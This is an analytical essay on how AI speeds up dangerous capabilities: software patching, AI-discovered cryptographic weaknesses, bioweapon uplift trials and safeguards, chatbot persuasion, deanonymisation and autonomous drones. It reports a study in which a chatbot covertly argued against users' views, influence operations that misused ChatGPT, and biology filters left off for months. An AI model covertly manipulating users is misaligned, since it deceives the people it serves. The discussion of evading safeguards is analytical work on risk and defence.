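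A patch protects only the people who install it. In the example below, which uses illustrative figures, a defender finds a flaw on day 0. The patch takes 30 days to write and test, and users take another 60 days to install it. Before AI speeds up the attack, an attacker who knows about the flaw needs 30 days to build one. AI then cuts that to one day. Some attackers learn about the flaw only from the patch, by comparing the old code with the new. Others find it independently, which in this example also happens on day 0.

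| Situation | Patch released | Patch installed | Vulnerable days if the attacker learns from the patch | Vulnerable days if the attacker finds the flaw on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Day 30 | Day 90 | 30 | 60 |
| AI helps only the attacker | Day 30 | Day 90 | 59 | 89 |
| AI also cuts patch writing to 2 days | Day 2 | Day 62 | 59 | 61 |
| Users also install within 3 days | Day 2 | Day 5 | 2 | 4 |

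Writing a patch faster helps only against attackers who already know about the flaw. It doesn't help against those who learn of the flaw from the patch, because they can start working on an attack only when the patch comes out, which is also when users can start installing it. Installing patches faster helps against both kinds of attacker. If developers find and fix a flaw before they release the program, users are never exposed to it.

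Installing patches is slow for organisational reasons. A hospital may have to test a patch on its own systems and find a time when it can safely switch them off. Some old equipment cannot accept patches and stays vulnerable until someone replaces it. Anthropic therefore also recommends defences that don't depend on any one patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs.

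### When a mathematical advance becomes a security problem

Most security flaws are programming mistakes, but a weakness in cryptography can lie in the mathematics itself, which leaves even a perfectly written program vulnerable. Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network. It relies on calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. In RSA, one common method, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method, relies on a different problem. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. People trust these methods because mathematicians have tried for decades to break them and failed, and AI labour can now make far more attempts.

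In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither attack affected a system in use.

The next discoveries did affect cryptography in use. On 2 December, the NSA, the American agency that breaks foreign codes and protects government secrets, issued a joint statement with two other US agencies. They wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some current cryptography, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

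In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government, but they have not made public which algorithms are affected, the methods they used or the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

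Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery is new and valid. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said people generally should not worry about their bank accounts.

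*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues outsiders have used to try to work out which algorithms are affected. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was "broken". Neither company has confirmed this.

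Cryptographers call a method broken if an attack needs much less work than the method's designers intended. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve should take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A hypothetical attack that took 2<sup>100</sup> steps would be 268 million times faster, but a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. A real attack may be much better or worse. A method could therefore be broken without being in immediate danger, although someone may improve the attack later.

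Soghoian criticises the secrecy because organisations that don't know what is weak can't tell what to replace first. He fears that they will panic and rush upgrades that take important systems down. The case for secrecy is that even naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look. Both arguments have force, but secrecy probably won't last, because two companies made such discoveries separately, and they note in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The delay therefore helps mainly if people use it to replace the old methods.

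### Why replacing cryptography takes years

The replacement is *post-quantum cryptography*, which uses mathematical problems that should resist both ordinary computers and future quantum ones. The companies said the new standards do not share the weaknesses they found. NIST (2026), the American standards body, said it remained confident in the standards and urged organisations to switch faster. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

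Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. The other dates in the table come from Martin, Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) and EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

| Who | What has to switch | When |
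|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Methods for agreeing on secret keys | 2030 |
| British organisations | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Digital signatures | 2031 |
| Organisations that follow NIST's standards | Everything that still uses the old public-key methods | End of 2035 |

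The last date will probably move, because NIST has promised a faster timetable. The British dates have not changed, and Whitehouse stressed that they "aren't optional".

Switching to a new encryption method does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt when they can. Suppose a spy records a message in 2027 that has to stay secret until 2040, and an attack on the old method becomes practical in 2033. The spy can then read it seven years too early, even if the sender switched in 2030. Replacing digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, is less urgent. A forger can exploit the old method only while systems still accept it, so switching before the attack becomes practical is enough.

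AI can help write the new code, but an organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old methods. In its guidance, the NSA asks operators to list these places and decide what to do about equipment that cannot be updated. Critical infrastructure may be among the slowest to change because its operators often lack money and staff.

Organisations may also have to switch more than once. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate result that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Outside cryptographers judged that the result does not threaten cryptography in use, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) says cryptography is developing faster than people are used to, and advises organisations to keep pace. In practice, that means building systems whose cryptography is easy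 to replace.

The cryptographer Matthew Green argued that the timing is helpful because the world is already choosing new cryptographic methods, so AI can expose weak ones before everyone depends on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). The attack on HAWK, for example, came while the method was still only a candidate. But Green's argument depends on some of the underlying mathematical problems remaining hard to solve, and exposing weak methods early does not help people whose encrypted messages an adversary has already stored.

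### Will defenders win in the long run?

Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to make software far more secure by catching flaws before release. Developers can also use AI to prove mathematically that the most important parts of a program behave as intended. An attacker with an equally good model would then find few flaws that the defender had missed.

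However, an attacker needs only one flaw, so the defender has to find nearly all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the defender removes 900 of them, the attacker still has a 63% chance. The chance falls to about 10% only when the defender has removed 990. Fixing many flaws may therefore bring little safety until very few are left. Defenders would also have to search again as models improve, because better models could find flaws that earlier ones missed, and every new version of a program may add more.

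The result will probably differ between kinds of software. A browser with many engineers and automatic updates could soon be much safer. A water company with 20-year-old control equipment has no comparable way to benefit, while AI makes attacks on it cheaper. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare. Some of these companies sell security products and gain from urgency, but slow patching supports their concern.

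### What forecasters expect

In May and June 2026, the LEAP expert panel forecast the losses from cybercrime that victims report to the FBI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | 2025 (actual) | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $21 billion | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $21 billion | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

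Experts' median forecasts put losses in 2031 about 52% higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Both forecasts imply that losses will grow more slowly than they have recently. Reported losses have doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022, growing about 27% a year, compared with 22% in the rapid scenario and 14% in the slow one. If the recent growth continued, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031, close to the $93 billion that experts gave a one-in-four chance of reaching or exceeding if AI progress is rapid.

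Most of the reasons experts gave involve deception rather than software flaws. They expect criminals to fake voices and videos, select victims automatically and personalise messages. A patch can't stop someone from believing a convincing phone call, so better software would prevent only some of the losses. The forecasts also predate the cryptography findings.

Data on past losses are also poor. The FBI counts only what victims report, and worldwide estimates vary in quality. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 of these estimates and warns that security companies may publish inflated figures for commercial reasons. It will therefore be hard to tell how much of any future increase in losses AI has caused.

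Rare disasters could matter more than everyday crime. The median expert on the panel saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a study of a catastrophic attack on the US power grid, defined as a blackout that affects about 100 million people for roughly a week. Such a blackout would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid to date. Past attacks are an imperfect guide to what AI could make possible, but an attacker would need much more than new software flaws to cause a blackout on that scale.

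## Does the laboratory bottleneck protect against biological weapons?

Cell and animal biology ranks fifth of the seven fields because so much of the work happens in the laboratory. This seems reassuring, because if AI labour speeds up biology late, it should also make biological weapons easier to build late, and governments would have time to prepare.

The inference that the laboratory bottleneck protects against biological weapons depends on two assumptions. The first is that laboratory biology will speed up later than software and mathematics, which good evidence supports. The second is that building a weapon takes the same slow work as making a discovery, which is largely true of a new weapon but much less true of a copy of a known one.

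### Why biological weapons have been hard to make

In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues that the main obstacle to building biological weapons is knowledge, much of it tacit. She bases this on interviews with scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes. She says officials have often thought such weapons easy to build because they reason as they would about nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is getting scarce material. Biological equipment has civilian uses and anyone can buy it, so that obstacle seems to be missing.

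Even excellent biologists lacked that knowledge at first. When the Soviet Union set up a weapons institute called Vector in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists, who still needed about five years to learn the work even with training from experienced weapons scientists. American scientists, who had no earlier programme to learn from, told Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades. Skill with one microbe also transfers poorly to another, so a group that switches microbes after failing starts almost from scratch. By her account, only the Soviet Union and the United States ever succeeded in developing biological weapons, and their success was limited.

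Terrorists have been less successful with biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. It used a chemical weapon in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people.

This history is strong evidence that a lack of know-how held back past programmes, but weaker evidence about future attackers, because there were few programmes, the largest were military, and none had AI. Armies want weapons that they can store and that work predictably, but terrorists may not need either quality. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the know-how barrier, since new tools require their own expertise, according to a George Mason University summary of her views (2024). But Revill and Jefferson argued in 2014 that information technology was weakening part of that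 barrier.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best test of whether AI lowers the barrier took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading chatbots without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, four hours a day for eight weeks, with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using chatbots.

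The participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial is not known to cause disease. The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
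| The same, counting only people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no significant difference to the main result. The people with AI did better at four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant for the whole group. They finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner and tended to get further in tasks they did not complete. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

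The range is wide because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it, but few in either group did. The trial therefore had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

The study also differed from a real attempt in ways that bias the result in opposite directions. The organisers provided a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to join the steps into a complete project. A novice making a real attempt would find the work harder. But the participants used chatbots from mid-2025, and today's models are much better. The barrier is also not absolute without AI. Nine of the 153 novices completed the central tasks within eight weeks, and five of those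 nine had no chatbot.

### Was it lack of skill or bad advice?

The trial at first seemed to show that people failed because they lacked practical skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, focusing on one task that only 12 people in the AI group had completed. The original analysis recorded that 56 people had requested the right materials, so most of them appeared to have failed in the laboratory work itself.

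The notebooks show that 27 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, often after bad advice from a chatbot. Only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41% instead of 21%. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right materials and method, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, so a new trial could well show a larger effect.

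Other studies also suggest that AI helps more at the computer than at the bench. The table draws on a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

| Participants | Where they worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 people, 2025 | Laboratory | No evidence that AI helped |
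| 10 people, 2025 | Laboratory | The AI group did better, but there were too few people to be sure |
| 153 novices, the trial above | Laboratory | No significant difference in the main result |
| 57 novices, 2026 | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |

One would expect this pattern if AI speeds up thinking more than physical work. So the laboratory bottleneck gives some protection against novices, but no public trial has measured how much protection remains with the models of late 2026.

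### What an attacker can leave out

Unlike a scientist, who gets credit only for finding something new, an attacker can copy known work. Copying requires less original judgement and makes more use of the written record. This suits AI, which is weakest at deciding which new experiment to try and strongest on subjects that many people have written about.

An attacker also skips most of the checks that slow down legitimate biology. Nobody has to approve the work, review the results or test anything for safety in patients. The attacker can tolerate unreliable results, too. A drug has to work in most of the people who take it, but an attacker who fails nine times and succeeds once may still do enormous harm.

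An attacker can certainly ignore the rules, which undermines any forecast of biological risk based on how long it takes to develop medicines. It is less certain that copying existing work gives an attacker an advantage. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, a procedure that is clearly explained in a book can still be difficult to carry out, because success depends on things that people see and feel as they work. An attacker can also try again after failing, as Aum Shinrikyo did, but repeated failure gives the police more time to notice.

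In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio reject the idea of a single tacit-knowledge barrier. They distinguish basic laboratory skills, which people can learn in weeks or months, from expert judgement, which takes years to acquire. Expert judgement includes working out why an experiment has failed in a way that nobody has described. Basic skills are common, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022 alone. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

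If they are right, the barrier is low for many people. The number of graduates shows that many people have the basic skills, but not that those skills are enough to build a weapon, and the Soviet and American experience suggests they are not. The two sides may disagree partly because they define success differently, since a state wanted a dependable weapon and a terrorist might settle for much less. Outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement, because the details that would settle it are too dangerous to publish.

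### Replacing the mentor and the hands

Vector's scientists learned from people who had done the work before. Terrorists and novices working alone usually have no such mentor. AI could partly fill that role by answering questions at any hour and suggesting what went wrong. It did this poorly in the 2025 trial. Participants' confidence in the chatbots fell between the second week and the eighth, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

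YouTube's popularity also suggests that people can learn some tacit skills by watching others. AI models that can interpret pictures and video might therefore teach more than text-only advice can, although 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The LabBench results suggest that AI is still weak at expert judgement. AI could plausibly replace much of a mentor's basic teaching, but there is little evidence that it can replace a mentor's judgement.

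An attacker without manual laboratory skills might pay someone else to do the work or use robots. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which followed them and assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. Commercial services such as Ginkgo's already run experiments for outside customers.

Autonomous laboratories are a serious concern for the future, but they are weak evidence that the practical barrier to making biological weapons has already gone. They still do a narrow range of work, and engineers have to set them up for each new kind of experiment. Using a commercial laboratory also involves another company, which can check customers' identities, keep records and refuse suspicious work. That company may see only part of a project, so checking the customer matters as much as checking the order. If such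 laboratories become cheap and common before they adopt these checks, they could remove much of the protection that manual skill provides today.

### Novices, experts and states

Most public trials have tested novices, who may not be the people AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why AI helped trained researchers in other studies but did little for the novices in theirs. The argument makes sense, but it needs to be tested in a trial that compares people with different levels of training.

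Experts and states already have much of what novices lack, including laboratories, staff and money, so they would gain less from help with basic technique than from faster analysis and planning. AI may be less useful for supplying the weapons-specific knowledge that took Vector five years to acquire, since most of it was never made public. But competent staff could fill such gaps by experiment, and AI might reduce the number of attempts they need.

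There is some evidence that states are interested in biological weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons work. In two cases, researchers wanted help making dangerous viruses more potent in order to study them. Such research can have a peaceful purpose, and Anthropic could not be sure of anyone's intent. It concluded that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat from Claude, but that significant dual-use research is associated with "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access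 controls".

These groups require different policies. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises an analysis arguing that governments may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but mostly have to deter a state. The laboratory bottleneck may likewise stop a novice completely, but it only delays a state that can pay for years of practice.

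Bettelheim and Owens describe a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% believed that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will increase it within two to three years. Their main concern was that AI lowers the barrier for less-skilled people and states. But expert opinion has been a poor guide here before. When Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could build a particular weapon, he first said it would be easy. After she asked him to go through the stages one by one, he concluded that it was not so simple.

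### Chatbots and biological design tools

A chatbot mainly helps people find, understand and apply existing knowledge. A *biological design tool* is a model trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, that predicts how a molecule will behave or proposes a new one. AlphaFold is the best-known predictive tool. In August 2026 a team at Stanford reported that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. Bettelheim and Owens call this the first use of generative AI to create an organism not seen in nature.

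Chatbots mainly make known weapons easier to copy, but design tools could make new ones possible. Researchers from six universities warned earlier in 2026 that current tools can predict how pathogens evolve and propose new viral sequences. They also warned that developers often release such tools without basic safety tests. Until recently, people needed considerable skill to use these tools, but that protection is weakening because general-purpose agents can now run specialised software. On the three computer tasks in ABC-Bench, every agent tested did better than the median expert.

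But a design is only a prediction until somebody makes and tests it. The laboratory bottleneck therefore protects most against new weapons, for the same reason that it slows drug discovery. Another obstacle is that few datasets link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Experts quoted by Bettelheim and Owens warn that training models on such data could make dangerous pathogens easier to create. Today's design tools are more worrying when used by a well-equipped team than by a novice, and better predictions would make them more dangerous by reducing the number of experiments needed.

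### Where companies place their models

AI companies test whether new models could help someone build a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices build one. Anthropic added such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which it called a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

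Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the two thresholds the company now uses. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, including the mid-tier Claude Sonnet 5.5, which shows how quickly such abilities reach cheaper models. It has not placed any model above CB-2. In June 2026 it called that verdict "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards (*Claude Fable 5*). It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and on Mythos 5.2 in November.

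The CB-2 threshold, which concerns new weapons, has also changed. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic says its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new definition. It calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, but some current models might have crossed the old threshold if its wording is taken literally.

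Anthropic has added protection without waiting for CB-2. When it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it blocked almost all questions about biology. It relaxed the block in August, but still passes dual-use requests to a less capable model.

These thresholds are the most direct evidence that biological risk can rise before laboratory biology speeds up. Anthropic thinks its models can meaningfully help with known weapons now, while robots and autonomous laboratories are still uncommon. That judgement is cautious, and it concerns how much a model could help, not whether a novice would succeed, so it is compatible with the 2025 trial.

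### Would the tests give warning in time?

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by asking people to plan demanding projects with its help, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. People had 16 hours, or two working days, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, so they worked about 7.5 times as fast. The same estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

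Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability. Each model does a little better than the last, and Anthropic has not said clearly what score would cross the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests setting warning levels between the two thresholds, so that a company has less room to reinterpret the results afterwards.

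*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also supports Anthropic's verdict on that model but criticises how the company reached it. The verdict relied on subjective assessments by possibly fewer than ten experts, and Anthropic did not report any outside check of its biological and chemical tests. In one automated test, people may have had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model, which could have hidden some of its ability.

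Some companies can afford only rough tests. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a small group of novices wrote plans on paper with either Reflection's new model or an existing one, Kimi K3. There was no statistically significant difference between the two models' results, and the test could not measure laboratory skill. It measured only whether the new model would help an attacker more than one already available. Successive models could each pass this kind of test while the total help they gave an attacker kept growing.

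Laboratory trials measure what matters most, which is what people can actually do, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session. At the rate METR has measured, the length of software tasks that AI can do would have roughly tripled in that time. Biology may not advance at the same rate, but by the time a laboratory trial is published, better models have already replaced most of those it tested. Written tests are faster and so more current, but they give companies weaker evidence of what people could actually do. The doubts about early warning are therefore well founded, even though outside reviewers have so far agreed with Anthropic's verdicts.

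A correct warning is also useless if the safeguards are off. The Next Web reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched these with an AI model, excluded its own tests from the suspicious results, read the rest, and found no clear misuse. But it had overlooked the gap for eleven months, and said that similar gaps might exist.

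### Medicine has to wait when an attacker does not

Most medical protection against a biological attack has to go through trials, regulatory review and manufacture. An attacker needs none of these, so AI can help an attacker finish sooner without helping patients get a medicine much sooner.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker's project takes two years, half of it spent on learning and planning. If AI makes that half 10 times faster, the project takes about 13 months, which is 1.8 times as fast. Developing a typical drug would be at most 1.4 times as fast, even if AI made discovery instant, because trials and review would still take time. Emergency measures can shorten those steps, but COVID-19 had spread around the world before vaccines were ready.

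This asymmetry is one of the best-supported steps in the argument because it depends on how long trials take, not on a forecast of what AI will do. It doesn't mean that attackers will usually win, since they work in secret, usually with few people, and the cells they culture grow no faster than anyone else's. Defenders can work openly in thousands of laboratories, have far more money, and can start before an attack if they know what to prepare for.

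| | Copy of a known pathogen | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from the laboratory bottleneck | Weaker, because others have already done the research | Stronger, because somebody has to make and test the design |
| How AI helps an attacker most | Explaining and troubleshooting known work | Predicting which designs might work |
| Most likely attacker | A trained individual, a small group or a state | A well-equipped team or a state |
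| Can specific medicines be ready in advance? | Often, if someone pays for the trials | Rarely, because nobody knows the target |

The threat likely to come first, an attack with a known pathogen, is therefore also the one medicine can best prepare for. If developers start now on vaccines and drugs for known pathogens, they can finish most of the years of testing before an attack. For a newly designed pathogen, they would have to start after the first cases, so early protection would depend mainly on measures that don't require identifying the pathogen, such as cleaning indoor air.

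## Which other dangerous technologies would come early, and which late?

The five properties that separate fast fields from slow ones also apply to dangerous technologies. The table shows how large each obstacle is for a government or group that wants to develop or use each technology. These ratings are judgements, like the ranking of fields.

| Technology | Physical work | Data | Regulation | Tacit skill | Verification |
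|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by chatbot | None | Small | Small | Small | Small |
| Surveillance of online activity | Small | Small | Depends on the country | Small | Medium |
| Autonomous weapons: software | Medium | Medium | Small in wartime | Medium | Small in wartime |
| Autonomous weapons: manufacturing | Large | Small | Medium | Medium | Small |
| Chemical weapons | Large | Medium | Large | Large | Large |
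| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Large | Very large | Large | Large |

### Persuasion needs an audience

Developers can find out within minutes whether an argument works by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this with 76,977 people in Britain. They used the results to train a model that predicts which reply will change someone's mind most. With its help, a small, freely available chatbot moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, up from 6. That was at least as much as a much larger OpenAI model moved them, so effective persuasion doesn't require access to the best AI.

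Chatbots can also be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, and it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Its advantage came from speed and volume. It replied almost instantly, averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

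The people in these experiments had agreed to the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

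The hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The hidden persuasion had a smaller effect partly because 40% of the people in that group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their average shift would be only about 0.06. The comparison favours the open conversation because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately. In the British experiments, about 40% of the effect remained a month later. At that rate, 0.36 would shrink to about 0.14, still four times the effect of the hidden persuasion.

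The main limit on persuasion is people's attention, which AI labour does not increase. A small effect could still matter if a company steered a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. In one study, hidden persuasion shifted support for a specific basic-income policy by about one percentage point. A shift of that size could decide a close vote, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out no effect.

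Real influence campaigns face the same bottleneck. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted few likes or replies.

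Both campaigns spread furthest when they drew on the credibility of real staff or real publications. OpenAI wrote that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. LAist reported that OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters in 2024 that AI helps with volume and translation but not with distribution. But OpenAI can see only the campaigns that use its own models, so a more successful one may have gone unnoticed.

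### Surveillance does not

Surveillance avoids the bottleneck that limits persuasion, because a government can watch people who never agreed to talk to it. Much of the data already exists. Just Security notes that the US government buys records of Americans' movements and contacts from commercial data brokers. The main constraint used to be the time people needed to read it all.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of that work AI can do. The researchers took 338 users of an online forum who had publicly linked their real identities, removed the identifying details and asked AI agents to work out who the users were. The agents correctly named 67% of them and wrongly named 7%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, whereas an investigator might have needed hours. People who hide their identity carefully would be harder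 to find, so the agents would probably name fewer than 67% of them correctly. Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of false matches to change less. If it stayed the same, a government that ran the agents on a million accounts would pay at most $4 million and wrongly identify about 74,000 people. That many errors would deter a careful police force, but not necessarily a government that wants to frighten its critics.

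The law is the main obstacle to AI surveillance. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) argues that bans on facial recognition and stronger privacy rules could still slow it. But the governments most likely to abuse surveillance also write the laws that would restrain it. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance technology. Surveillance is therefore likely to be the first of these dangers to arrive in countries where the law is weakest.

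### Autonomous weapons: fast software, slow factories

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine already use drones with AI that recognises targets, navigates and steers the drone to them. Battles between hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones haven't happened yet, but McAuliffe considers them plausible within a few years. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

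The software improves quickly because the war tests it every day. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* describes how fast the technology is changing. War also weakens the legal obstacle. McAuliffe fears that the pressure to win will push aside human decisions about proportionate force and the protection of civilians.

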